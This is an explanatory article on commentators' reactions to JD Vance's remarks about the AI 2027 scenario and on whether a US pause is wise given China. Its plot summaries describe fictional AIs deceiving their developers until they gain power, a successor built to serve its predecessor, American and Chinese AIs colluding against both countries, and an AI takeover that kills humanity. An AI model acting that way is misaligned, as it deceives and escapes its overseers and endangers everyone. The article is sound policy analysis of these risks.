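# How AI safety commentators responded to JD Vance's remarks on AI 2027

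## What Vance said about AI 2027 in May 2025

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027, a recent paper. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the United States and China race to build machines far more capable than people, and the race ends in either human extinction or a narrow escape. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Writers and researchers who worry about advanced AI have disagreed about his remarks ever since. Some took hope from his having read the scenario, while others focused mostly on his comment about China.

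### The scenario

AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025. Four people at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit forecasting group in Berkeley, California, wrote its content: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, quit OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the think tank RAND, Larsen founded an AI policy group in Washington, and Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style, according to *AI 2027*. The group had also run more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which hundreds of people in total acted out how such a future might go.

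The forecast depends on AI taking over AI research. In the story, AI systems become good enough in early 2027 to do the work of software engineers, which speeds up the building of their successors. Those successors automate the rest of AI research, and progress speeds up again until it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the arrival of superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible". In the third quarter of 2027, researchers at the leading American company find signs that their AIs are deceiving them and may be misaligned, meaning that the AIs pursue goals their developers did not intend. The story then has two endings, depending on whether the company chooses an easy fix or a thorough one. The easy fix leads to Race, in which people lose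 control of the AIs, meaning they can no longer correct or stop them, and the AIs finally kill everyone. The thorough fix leads to Slowdown, in which the AIs go on serving the people who run them.

There has been much confusion about how literally the authors meant the dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, and he accepted that any one detailed story is unlikely to come true. When they began writing, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought was equally likely to be too early or too late. By mid-May 2025, his guess had moved a year later, to 2028.

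### Vance in Paris, and Kokotajlo on the arms race

Vance had given a major speech on AI, with a very different emphasis, three months before he met Douthat. He spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of world leaders and technology executives, on his first foreign trip in office. An earlier summit had AI safety in its title, but Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said the administration would keep AI free of ideological bias and make it a source of jobs. He said AI would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who talked about that fear were missing the point. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his remark that nobody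 would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The Los Angeles Times described the speech as a rebuke to Europe in its headline, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Vance complained by name about the European Union's rules on online content and privacy.

Kokotajlo's conversation with Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), appeared on 15 May 2025, six days before Vance's. Douthat spent a good part of it on the arms race between the United States and China, which he thought crucial to how the scenario unfolds. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine being president and hearing from the superintelligences that they could transform the economy in one year if the government cut the red tape, but in ten years otherwise. Their forecasts would have excellent research behind them, and China would presumably be hearing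 something similar. Kokotajlo thought a president in that position would find the argument very hard to resist.

Kokotajlo then described what would happen if one country did resist. If both had superintelligence, but the United States kept its own locked up while China put its own to work in factories and the military, he said China would have complete technological dominance after a year or so. The best and cheapest products would all be Chinese, and fleets of new drones could defeat the American air force and army. China might even learn to shoot down American nuclear missiles, which would remove the threat of retaliation that deters a first strike. Douthat compared this to the darkest days of the Cold War, and Kokotajlo agreed.

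Kokotajlo then said that AI 2027 is a forecast, "but it's not a recommendation", and that events of this kind would be quite bad for humanity. He went on to explain why. Companies grade their AIs on how impressive their research is and add some honesty training, but they can't look inside the AIs to check whether that training worked, so they can only act on the lies they catch. The AIs may therefore learn to care about success and appearing good, and play along until they have enough hard power to stop pretending. Fear of China makes this worse because it pushes a government to hand over its economy and weapons quickly, while everything looks fine. Kokotajlo argued that a country that stops alone loses to its rival, but that if both keep racing, both may lose to their own AIs.

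### The interview in Rome

Vance offered Douthat an interview in Rome, where he was leading the American delegation to Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. Douthat wrote in his introduction that they talked at the US Embassy to the Vatican, just after Vance's private audience with the Pope. Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) dates that audience to 19 May. The Times released the episode, with a full transcript, on 21 May. They spent most of an hour on immigration, the courts and tariffs, and AI came up only towards the end. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the transcript of the AI discussion at length in *AI #117*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter. Vance's wording on the recording is a little looser than in the transcript, but the substance is the same.

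In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) opened the subject of AI by asking Vance how likely he thought it was to bring a profound economic revolution during the administration's term. Then, because the podcast's last guest had been prophesying "imminent AI-driven doom", he asked how much Vance worried about the downsides, specifying that he meant on a cultural scale rather than an apocalyptic one. Vance said little about extinction or runaway machines in his answers, but Douthat had asked him about cultural downsides instead.

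Vance discussed jobs first and was optimistic, much as he had been in Paris. He said that people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers today than there were then, doing somewhat different and more productive work for decent pay. He expected something similar for truck drivers, who might spend less time staring at a highway for 13 hours a day and more on the last mile of a delivery, with more sleep and higher wages. Douthat remarked that this assumed a slow pace of change by the standards of current predictions, and Vance agreed.

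Vance's view of work here plainly departed from the forecast in AI 2027, which he was about to mention. The bank teller story works only if machines leave some tasks for people to move into. Kokotajlo had told Douthat that sufficiently general AI would leave none, since it could do whatever new job a displaced worker might turn to. He also expected this change within a few years.

Vance said his real worry about AI was nearly everything outside the economy, starting with loneliness. He said young men and women were not dating, and so were not marrying or starting families, and he blamed much of this on dating apps and technology in general. He thought AI could make this "profoundly dark and negative". He pictured millions of American teenagers talking to chatbots designed to hold their attention, then finding other people less satisfying because people have wants and needs of their own. He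 mentioned that he had talked to the Pope about this trend that day, but said he would not give many details.

Vance then turned to security. He said that people could wake up very soon in a world without cybersecurity, where bank accounts were no longer safe, and that AI might cause strange things to happen in space that made communications systems hostile or useless. He said he was worried about "this stuff" and immediately added that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

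Vance said nothing more about AI 2027, and he did not give its title or its author's name. The identification is about as secure as an indirect reference can be, because Douthat had brought up his previous guest, who was Kokotajlo, a few minutes earlier. Vance added that he had not listened to the podcast, and Douthat assured him that the paper would have given him the gist. But the paper does not contain Kokotajlo's answers in the interview, including the remark about a forecast and a recommendation. Vance also did not say which parts of the paper he believed. He mentioned it right after a list of worries, which suggests that he took it seriously, but those worries were hacked bank accounts and broken satellites, and he never spoke of AIs that deceive their makers.

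Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way. He told Vance to leave aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", meaning the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Douthat, not Vance, introduced the phrase "arms race" in this part of the conversation, as a reason a pause might be hard.

Vance called it a good question and said he did not know the answer. He asked whether the People's Republic of China would fail to pause if the United States did, and whether Americans would then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He neither endorsed a pause nor said it would be wrong. His doubts were about a unilateral pause, in which one country halts while its rivals continue. He did not address a pause that China had agreed to join.

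Vance's reason matches the first half of what Kokotajlo had told Douthat four days earlier, that a country which stops alone may end up at the mercy of one that does not, but his answer does not include the second half. Douthat had asked about AI slipping out of anyone's control, and Vance answered about the danger of AI under Chinese control. A short reply to a question late in an interview is weak evidence of what a politician thinks, and Vance may simply have cited the difficulty Douthat had just raised.

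Vance ended by discussing the Pope. Douthat had raised the subject, noting that Leo XIV took his name in reference to Leo XIII, who worked out a Catholic response to the industrial age, and that the new Pope was thinking about a response to AI. Vance said that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership, at least not on the full scale that AI would demand, and that he thought the Church was. He called such leadership one of the most profound and positive things Leo could offer the world, and said it was one of his own prayers for the papacy.

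### Later accounts of the interview

Some later reports keep close to this. Axios' *First look* (2026), a July article about the AI Futures Project's next publication, says of Vance only that he read AI 2027. A January 2026 Guardian report, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, is more cautious and says only that he appeared to refer to the scenario.

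In the business magazine Inc., Leila Sheridan wrote that Vance had reportedly read AI 2027 and had later urged Pope Leo to provide international leadership to avoid the outcomes it describes (Sheridan, 2026, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*). Vance did say in the interview that he wanted the Pope to lead on AI and that this would be good for the whole world. But he was talking to Douthat about the Pope, the leadership he hoped for was moral, and he did not connect it with the scenario or any outcome in it. He had met the Pope earlier that day, and the only AI-related matter he said he had raised there was technology and the isolation of the young, though he may have said more in private.

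Sheridan's article also misdescribes the scenario. It says Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027, several months before the two endings of AI 2027 diverge. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several articles from that month contained "substantial errors". It wrote that it had never been confident that AI as generally capable as a person would arrive in 2027, and it listed Inc. and the Guardian, which had been careful in its reporting on Vance, among the outlets that had implied otherwise.

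In the May 2025 interview, Vance mentioned AI 2027 in one sentence, repeated none of its warnings, and proposed no talks or agreement with anyone. The only foreign government he brought up in connection with AI was China's, as a reason why a pause might not work. The interview does not support another version that circulates online, in which he referred to the scenario's warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI.

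## Was it good news that the Vice President had read it?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people are on course to build AI that kills them, and he does not expect much help from politicians. On 22 May 2025, the day after the Times released the interview, he told his readers he was surprised "in a good way" that Vance had read AI 2027. He thought Vance was really thinking about the subject. Vance seemed to him to be giving his own opinions in the passage about lonely teenagers and chatbots, though not in the first half of the interview.

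Mowshowitz was judging Vance by a low standard. In the same issue, he praised a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson and agreed with her that politicians were killing even basic transparency rules for the most advanced AI because they cared only about market share and beating China. By comparison, a Vice President who worried aloud about AI was a pleasant change. Mowshowitz added that Vance still had some way to go, and he saw the answer about a pause as only an opening bid.

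### Vance on jobs

Mowshowitz had much less patience with what Vance said about work. He called the bank teller story a "zombie argument", meaning one that keeps coming back however often it is refuted. His objection was much the same as Kokotajlo's. Cash machines can hand out banknotes but can't advise anyone on a mortgage, so tellers could move into other work, whereas an AI that could learn the teller's new job would take that one too. Mowshowitz thinks workers can keep changing jobs for a while, but that once AI has taken enough jobs, many or most people will have no work they can do that anyone would pay for.

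Mowshowitz found what Vance said about truck drivers even less realistic. If trucks can drive themselves, companies will want fewer drivers, and he could think of nothing except a legal requirement that would keep a driver in every cab. Yet he agreed with Vance that jobs were not the main worry. He thought a government could redistribute money or, if necessary, create jobs that produce nothing, but that neither would help if people lost control of AI.

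Matthew Yglesias, a policy writer who treats catastrophe as only one of several possible outcomes, made a similar complaint in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*. He noted that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. This doesn't refute Vance, who was comparing today's number with that of the 1970s, but it makes his example less comforting. Yglesias thought it showed that the old predictions were wrong more about timing than direction. Driverless taxis were already running in several American cities, so he saw no technical reason why truck drivers' jobs should be safe even on the last mile of a delivery. He also thought Vance would have mocked anyone who defended foreign trade by saying it raises productivity, because moving car-parts factories to Mexico raised productivity but left some American towns without a purpose. Still,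 he gave Vance credit for engaging with AI in a way that Trump and most Democrats did not.

There is little sign that Vance accepted AI 2027's forecast. He was optimistic about jobs and expected truckers to be better rested and better paid, which someone who believed even a slower version of the scenario would have trouble expecting. So the good news was mostly that he had paid attention to the scenario.

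### Essays that politicians read

Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and technology, called the news another win for the "essay meta" in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. In competitive games, the meta is whatever strategy currently works best, so he meant that long essays are a good way to influence powerful people. He argued that senior politicians and their staff, whether or not one likes them, will get their information from somewhere. If a careful writer does not supply it, an ordinary explainer or a pundit on a business channel will.

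Mowshowitz mentioned an earlier case, in which Ivanka Trump had read *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He said he should probably try harder to write such things himself.

McKenzie's advice seems right, but it only covers how to get read. Both essays prominently feature a race with China, which people in Washington were worrying about long before either came out, and politicians may pick up an essay because it deals with something they are already thinking about. Neither McKenzie nor Mowshowitz had any evidence about which parts of AI 2027 had stayed with Vance.

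### What the authors have said

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have made no known public comment on Vance having read the scenario, so it is unclear whether they were pleased. Their general remarks about attention from governments are a poor basis for guessing, though they give some idea of what the group hoped such attention would achieve.

A few weeks after publication, and apparently before Vance spoke, Kokotajlo and colleagues rounded up the early reactions on their blog. They joked that they had been aiming for internet memes and that interest from policymakers was "just icing on the cake". They replied more seriously to Max Harms, who had criticised them for expecting basically sane AI policy from the Trump administration. They said the administration's policies varied wildly in quality, but they took its recent turn against letting China have the H20, an AI chip made by the American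 company Nvidia, as a sign that it could listen to smart people. The H20 decision is weak evidence that anyone in the administration was worried about misaligned AI, since a politician who cared only about beating China would have done the same.

Later in 2025, Kokotajlo said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers tackling large global problems, that part of the motivation for AI 2027 was to "wake up the world". The heads of AI companies were talking openly about building superintelligence within a few years. Many researchers inside and outside the companies believed this would happen, though the talk was easy to dismiss as marketing.

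He also said that governments were gradually waking up, and he thought they would eventually see an intelligence explosion in another country, meaning a runaway speed-up of AI research done by AI, as a threat to their own existence, much as they would see a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. If he is right, this awareness is a mixed blessing, because a government that grasps how powerful AI will be may respond by racing harder. Kokotajlo said in the same interview that he did not expect international regulation to slow things down. By August 2026 he was content with the scenario's overall reception, telling Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it had gone "mega viral" and that he and his colleagues thought it had helped to advance the discussion.

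AI 2027 includes an unnamed vice president, and some readers thought the story flattered Trump and Vance. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had meant to depict a bumbling government captured by company lobbyists, even in the happier ending, and he apologised that this had not come through. If people who follow AI forecasts closely missed the point, Vance may well have missed it too.

Others have mostly cited Vance to show how widely the scenario was read. The 80,000 Hours summary of its interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, puts the readership at over a million people in the first few weeks, including Vance. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing another interview for the same podcast in 2026, called it a scenario read by millions, again including Vance. These figures are probably too high. On the podcast, Rodriguez had said that about a million people visited the web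 page, which fits the authors' own early count of almost a million visitors. The text runs to about 50 pages, so many of those visitors can't have finished it, though Vance said he had read it.

### Marcus on why the scenario might backfire

Shortly after the interview, Gary Marcus argued in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that all this attention was doing harm. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as unreliable and oversold. But he also wrote that the world was unprepared for superhuman AI, especially if it was misaligned, and that the United States had passed almost no laws to deal with the risks. He highly doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area, would arrive within three years, but he could not promise that it would take more than ten. He "mostly" saluted the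 authors' intention, which he took to be to frighten people into acting, and he understood why they wanted to slow the race.

Marcus thought the scenario was speeding the race up instead, in two ways. First, it amounted to free advertising for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which want investors to believe that AGI is imminent so that they can raise enormous sums. He thought that having an independent group with a gift for storytelling say much the same drew attention away from the flaws in the companies' own claims and gave them more money and political power. Second, it encouraged governments to make short-term choices, such as planning around export controls, when he believed China would catch up anyway. He would have preferred long-term research into kinds of AI that are easier to make safe.

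The second was that the story relies so heavily on conflict between the United States and China. Marcus argued that this feeds the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who favour a hard line against the other, and that frightened governments would then give more money and power to the companies racing fastest and spend less on reducing the risks. He complained that AI 2027 never considered working with China, though he was writing mainly about the darker of its two endings. In 2017 he had proposed a global research effort modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that many European countries run together, and he thought one devoted to AI safety might avoid the dangers AI 2027 describes.

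The charge that AI 2027 is advertising depends largely on whether AGI is far off. If it is, AI 2027 supports a false sales pitch. If AGI is near, AI 2027 is a true warning, which might still help the companies raise money but would be much harder to call marketing. Marcus tried to show that the scenario was extremely improbable by supposing that it required eight unlikely steps, each with a 5 per cent chance, which gives about 4 in 100 billion. But he chose the 5 per cent figure as an illustration, and he treated the steps as independent, although the scenario's central idea is that AI which is good at research makes the later steps easier.

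He also expected AI agents that help with AI research to remain at the demonstration stage for years, which now looks wrong. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AIs were already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they had not fully automated the research.

Marcus named no investor or official who had acted differently because of the scenario. Investors were putting large sums into AI regardless of the scenario. In their round-up, Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $30 billion though it had never made a product.

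Marcus's argument about hawks is harder to dismiss. Vance's worry about Chinese AI fits it quite well, although Marcus mentioned the Vice President only as a famous reader. But almost two months before AI 2027 came out, Vance had already promised in Paris that American AI would stay ahead. The scenario may have reinforced his fear of China or had no effect on it.

### Gyges and the case that the scenario failed

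The blogger SE Gyges made a similar charge that summer, using Vance as the main evidence. In August 2025, Gyges published a long critique of AI 2027, dismissing nearly every important detail of the forecast and comparing the whole thing to a pitch to OpenAI's investors, though Gyges did not think the authors intended it as one. A defender of the scenario reposted the critique with objections on an online forum where many people who worry about AI write. Gyges, who had learned of the Vance interview only after finishing the critique, brought it up in the argument that followed.

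Gyges worries about the dangers of AI but does not think the current projects are very likely to produce superintelligence, and so believes there is time. In Gyges's view, an arms race gives everyone involved terrible incentives, and the United States more or less declared this one by itself. The remedies Gyges listed go well beyond the thorough fix in the Slowdown ending. They include nationalising the companies, not developing the technology at all, and an international agreement under which a consortium would develop it.

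Gyges argued that it matters little that AI 2027 was never meant to recommend a race, because readers take it as a cautionary tale about competition with China. Vance had read it and still saw a pause mainly as something that might hurt America. Gyges concluded that if AI 2027 was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had failed completely. Gyges partly blamed the thriller style, in which the rivalry with China drives the plot and readers who don't already care about safety miss that part. Gyges added that only American AI ever turns out well in the story, so a reader could easily decide that making AI safe and making sure America wins are the same thing. The defender objected that racing is what kills everyone in one of the two endings.

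Another commenter thought Gyges was being uncharitable to Vance. American policymakers had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade, this person wrote, and their default response to any new technology was that the United States must win. They tended to see AI, like drones, as one more field in which to lead. That attitude predated AI 2027. A pause would obviously put the United States at some disadvantage in such a race, and it was reasonable of Vance to wonder whether China would pause too. He had not dismissed the idea out of hand, which the commenter took as a sign that he had some real understanding of loss of control. The commenter thought this was a big achievement for a single piece of writing.

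Gyges was not persuaded, and replied that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and keeping up with China will reject the pause every time. Gyges added that someone who wanted to inoculate them against all regulation would present them with exactly that choice.

The commenter and Gyges were partly answering different questions. The commenter was comparing Vance with an ordinary Washington politician, while Gyges was asking whether anything Vance said made a pause more likely. Vance could easily have been more open-minded than most of his colleagues and still nowhere near taking any action.

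Both also attributed too much of Vance's answer to the scenario. The commenter credited Vance with mentioning a pause, and Gyges blamed AI 2027 for the talk of an arms race, but Douthat had brought up both subjects. Gyges probably has the stronger practical argument, since an official who believes that pausing means losing to China has little reason to study how a pause might work. But Gyges's rule would predict a flat refusal, and Vance said he did not know.

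### What one interview can show about a reader

It is unclear whether AI 2027 changed Vance's mind, because he has not said when he read it, so we don't know what he thought just before. He sounded more worried in Rome than in his Paris speech, which is the nearest comparison. But the different settings alone could explain that, since he was speaking to foreign leaders about opportunity in Paris and answering a columnist's questions about the downsides in Rome.

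It is also hard to tell how sincere Vance was. Slow Boring described his remarks on jobs as a pitch to people in the technology industry who feared that worried voters would push politicians to regulate AI. Mowshowitz, reading the same transcript, thought the passage on loneliness was sincere. Both could be right, since they were judging different answers and Vance may have been sincere in only one. Neither judgement covers his answer about a pause, for which he seemed to have no prepared line.

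## Does the argument that China would not pause hold?

Vance answered Douthat with a question that implies an argument. If the United States paused, China might carry on and might then overtake it. Chinese control of the most advanced AI would be terrible for Americans. So it is unclear whether the US government could pause, even if AI seemed to be getting out of control.

Vance's argument is milder than the usual race argument, which concludes that the United States should not slow down at all. He concluded only that he did not know whether it should, and a reasonable doubt that China would pause was enough for that. Even Kokotajlo, who would like the race to slow down, had warned Douthat about what could happen to a country that held back alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a world in which China catches up with or overtakes America, and authoritarian governments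 set the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression. Anthropic has a commercial interest in American companies staying ahead, but the danger could still be real. The company mainly advised America to stop making it easier for China to catch up, which America could do with or without a pause.

Mowshowitz conceded much of this. He called a unilateral pause "a rough ask" for anyone who takes the stakes seriously and thinks the race is close enough to lose. He saw two ways around the problem. The United States could gain a strong enough position to slow down, as it does in one ending of AI 2027, or it could get China to slow down too. He thought Vance seemed open to a joint pause, and paraphrased Vance's answer as an offer to pause if it was needed and China did too. He was willing to accept that as an "opening bid", provided the government actually asked China.

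Vance did not offer to pause if China did. He raised one objection to a pause, which a joint pause would remove. That implies an offer only if he had no other objections, and his speech in Paris suggests that he had several.

The argument also depends on AI being extraordinarily powerful. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander, who later worked on AI 2027, asked who had won the race for electricity. He wrote that maybe Thomas Edison did, but that Edison's descendants do not rule the world and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is like electricity, the United States can come second without much harm. If AI is powerful enough to let one country enslave another, losing control of it would presumably be a disaster too, and that was the danger Douthat had asked about. A government could do a lot of harm with much weaker AI, but mostly to people it already rules. Vance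 seemed to see AI as both ordinary and extraordinarily powerful, since a few minutes earlier he had predicted slow change and better-rested truck drivers.

### The vote in AI 2027

Vance could have found his argument in AI 2027 itself. By August 2027 in the story, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 per cent. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has 20 per cent by itself. Its AIs make research go 25 times faster than people could manage alone, while those at DeepCent, the Chinese project, make it go 10 times faster. But DeepCent is only two months behind, partly because Chinese spies stole an OpenBrain model in February.

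In September of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it and go back to an older model. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the company hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and a unilateral pause "could hand the AI lead to China", along with control over the future. They make this argument in the narration, and no character responds to it.

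The endings split in October, when a committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in Race and 6–4 to slow down in Slowdown.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' Race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4. By November, the American lead has grown to three months. China's leader fears American power, and his safety researchers have persuaded him that the AIs may be misaligned, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President they see no reason to stop when they are winning, and he agrees. The Chinese AI is also misaligned, and it colludes with the American one against the people of both countries. After an arms build-up, the two governments sign a peace deal in 2029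 and replace both AIs with a joint successor, which has secretly inherited their goals. In 2030 it wipes out humanity with biological weapons.

In AI 2027's Slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down but does not really pause. It restricts Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the AI lying and shuts it down. The replacement reasons in plain English but makes research only about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December, OpenBrain has lost its two-month lead.

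The United States recovers because it has more chips. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, five times China's. By February 2028 it is ahead again, this time with AIs that its researchers have aligned. DeepCent's managers suspect that their own AI is misaligned, but they can't slow down without falling further behind, so they settle for a fix that does not work. In July, their AI secretly offers to betray China. The two AIs divide up the resources of space, with most going to the American side, and hide their bargain inside a peace treaty that both governments welcome.

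In this scenario, Vance was right that a country that slows down alone loses its lead, which happens within about two months. But a country with far more chips can regain it. The good outcome also requires researchers to learn to align a very capable AI in roughly three months, which looks optimistic. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that slowing down was the better choice, but they did not endorse either ending as a roadmap.

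In AI 2027, the Chinese government keeps asking for a joint pause, so it is odd for a reader of the story to ask whether China would refuse one. American diplomats ignore its approaches in August, and the President rejects its concessions in the Race ending. In the Slowdown ending, China wants a mutual slowdown so badly that it considers going to war to get one, but the two sides distrust each other and reach no agreement. A story is no evidence of what Beijing would really do, and any country that is behind has a good reason to ask everyone to stop. Still, the American government is at least as big an obstacle to a pause in the story as the Chinese government, which is the only one Vance asked about.

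China may not be the closest rival. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. A company that slowed down alone in that scenario would be overtaken by its American competitors before China. The government could slow all the American companies at once, so competition among them is a reason to involve the government in a pause rather than a reason against pausing.

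### If China's AI is misaligned too

S.K., a commenter who defended AI 2027 in an online argument with Gyges, thought Gyges had drawn the wrong moral from the story. S.K. pointed out that China does not pause in either ending and gets a misaligned AI in both, so the endings differ because of what the Americans do. S.K. thought that whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters much more than who builds it. Even if a civil war destroyed every American AI company, S.K. expected that DeepCent, with no competition left, would still automate its research and probably produce its own Agent-4. If the countries swapped roles, with China careful and the United States reckless, S.K. thought the American AI would either destroy the world or sell it to the Chinese Communist Party.

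If S.K. is right, Americans would not end up enslaved to Chinese AI in the way Vance feared, because China's leaders would not control it. But this does little to support a unilateral pause. If China is likely to build a misaligned AI, the United States could not prevent the resulting disaster just by stopping its own work. S.K.'s argument supports the same two options Mowshowitz saw, a joint pause or a slowdown short enough for the United States to stay ahead with an AI it can trust.

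Gyges replied that readers learn from a story driven by a race with China that it matters very much who wins, whatever its authors intended. Gyges thought it must not be very important which country anything happens in, and that anyone who takes an arms race as given has already chosen to lose. S.K. partly conceded this, admitting to having no idea how to rewrite the scenario to make its point completely clear.

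S.K. describes the plot of AI 2027 correctly, but Gyges is probably right about how people read it. The American AI turns out well only when the Americans slow down, so a careful reader should learn that winning the race is not enough. But even in the Slowdown ending, the President rejects a compromise with China for a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose", and the United States ends up ahead. A politician could easily finish that version believing that the United States should be careful and also win.

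### A worked example

Whether to pause depends on how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

Suppose that racing carries a 40 per cent risk of loss of control, from any country's AI, and that a unilateral American pause would cut that risk to 20 per cent but add a 30 per cent chance that China comes to dominate the world. Let loss of control count as 1 unit of harm and Chinese dominance as *d* units. The expected harm is 0.40 from racing and 0.20 + 0.30*d* from pausing, so pausing is better when *d* is less than two-thirds. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be half as bad as loss of control should favour a pause, while someone who thinks it would be three-quarters as bad should favour racing.

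The cut-off is the fall in the risk of loss of control divided by the added chance of Chinese dominance, so it moves a lot as the circumstances change:

| Choice, compared with racing at a 40% risk | Risk of loss of control | Added chance of Chinese dominance | Better than racing if dominance is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | 20% | 30% | two-thirds as bad as loss of control |
| Unilateral pause with a longer lead | 20% | 10% | twice as bad |
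| Unilateral pause, but China loses control of its AI in half the cases where it gets ahead | 35% | 15% | one-third as bad |
| Verified slowdown | 10% | 5% | six times as bad |

A longer US lead makes China less likely to overtake during a pause, so even people who fear Chinese dominance more than loss of control might accept one. S.K.'s point about misaligned Chinese AI weakens the case for a pause, because some cases of Chinese dominance would become loss of control and the pause would prevent less harm. A verified slowdown, in which each country can check that the other is complying, is the best option because it also slows Chinese projects and leaves only a small chance that China gets ahead by cheating.

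Most people who worry about superintelligence would put *d* below 1, since loss of control may mean that everyone dies. Some of their opponents agree, including a reader who commented on Alexander's blog. He or she was absolutely against a unilateral pause, but would rather have the Chinese government in control of runaway AI than nobody. These views are consistent, because even if *d* were 0.9, racing would still be the better choice in the basic case.

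People probably disagree more about the risk from racing than about *d*. Someone who puts that risk at 4 per cent, and thinks a unilateral pause would halve it while adding the same 30 per cent chance of Chinese dominance, should pause only if dominance is less than one-fifteenth as bad as loss of control. Vance has given no figure for either danger. His answer makes sense for someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, but much less for someone who believes AI 2027's forecast.

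### Safety rules are not a pause

Politicians and companies also use the race argument against measures far smaller than a pause, where it is much weaker. Alexander argued this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He did not mention Vance, and he accepted for the sake of argument that there is a race and that the United States should want to win it.

Alexander estimated that the US had about ten times China's computing power in late 2025, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. Safety campaigners, mainly through bills in California and New York, wanted to require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their AIs could help cause mass casualties. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed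 $25 million for a big company to do the same work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more he expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6, then a future model.

People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delays would bring the true cost to around 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The tenfold lead would then shrink to about 9.8-fold.

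Alexander thought chip exports mattered far more. He cited estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the government let Nvidia sell its advanced chips directly to China, the advantage would fall to about twofold. Alexander complained that some of the loudest people warning that safety rules would lose the race supported those sales. He also thought safety rules might help the United States, for example by making companies protect their models from Chinese spies.

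Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, agreed with most of this but thought 1 to 2 per cent was much too low. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that compliance slows down a whole organisation, not just the people doing it. He wrote that lawyers make up about 2.5 per cent of Facebook's staff but put a far greater strain on the business. He also doubted that China would remain what Alexander had described, a patient follower more interested in using AI than in building superintelligence. The Chinese government has often moved money very quickly once it decided something was important.

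Alexander replied that he had already counted this friction in his 1 per cent estimate. He had, but he got the figure by asking around, so it could easily be several times too low. Even if the true figure were 10 per cent, the United States would keep a roughly ninefold lead.

None of this addresses Vance's point, which was about a pause. A rule makes each training run slightly more expensive, while a pause stops the runs altogether. If the US lead is one to two years, a unilateral one-year pause would use up half to all of it. A pause of a month or two would use up much less, at least while progress continues at its 2025 speed. In AI 2027, where AIs do the research and a year's progress can take a week, even a pause that short uses up the whole lead.

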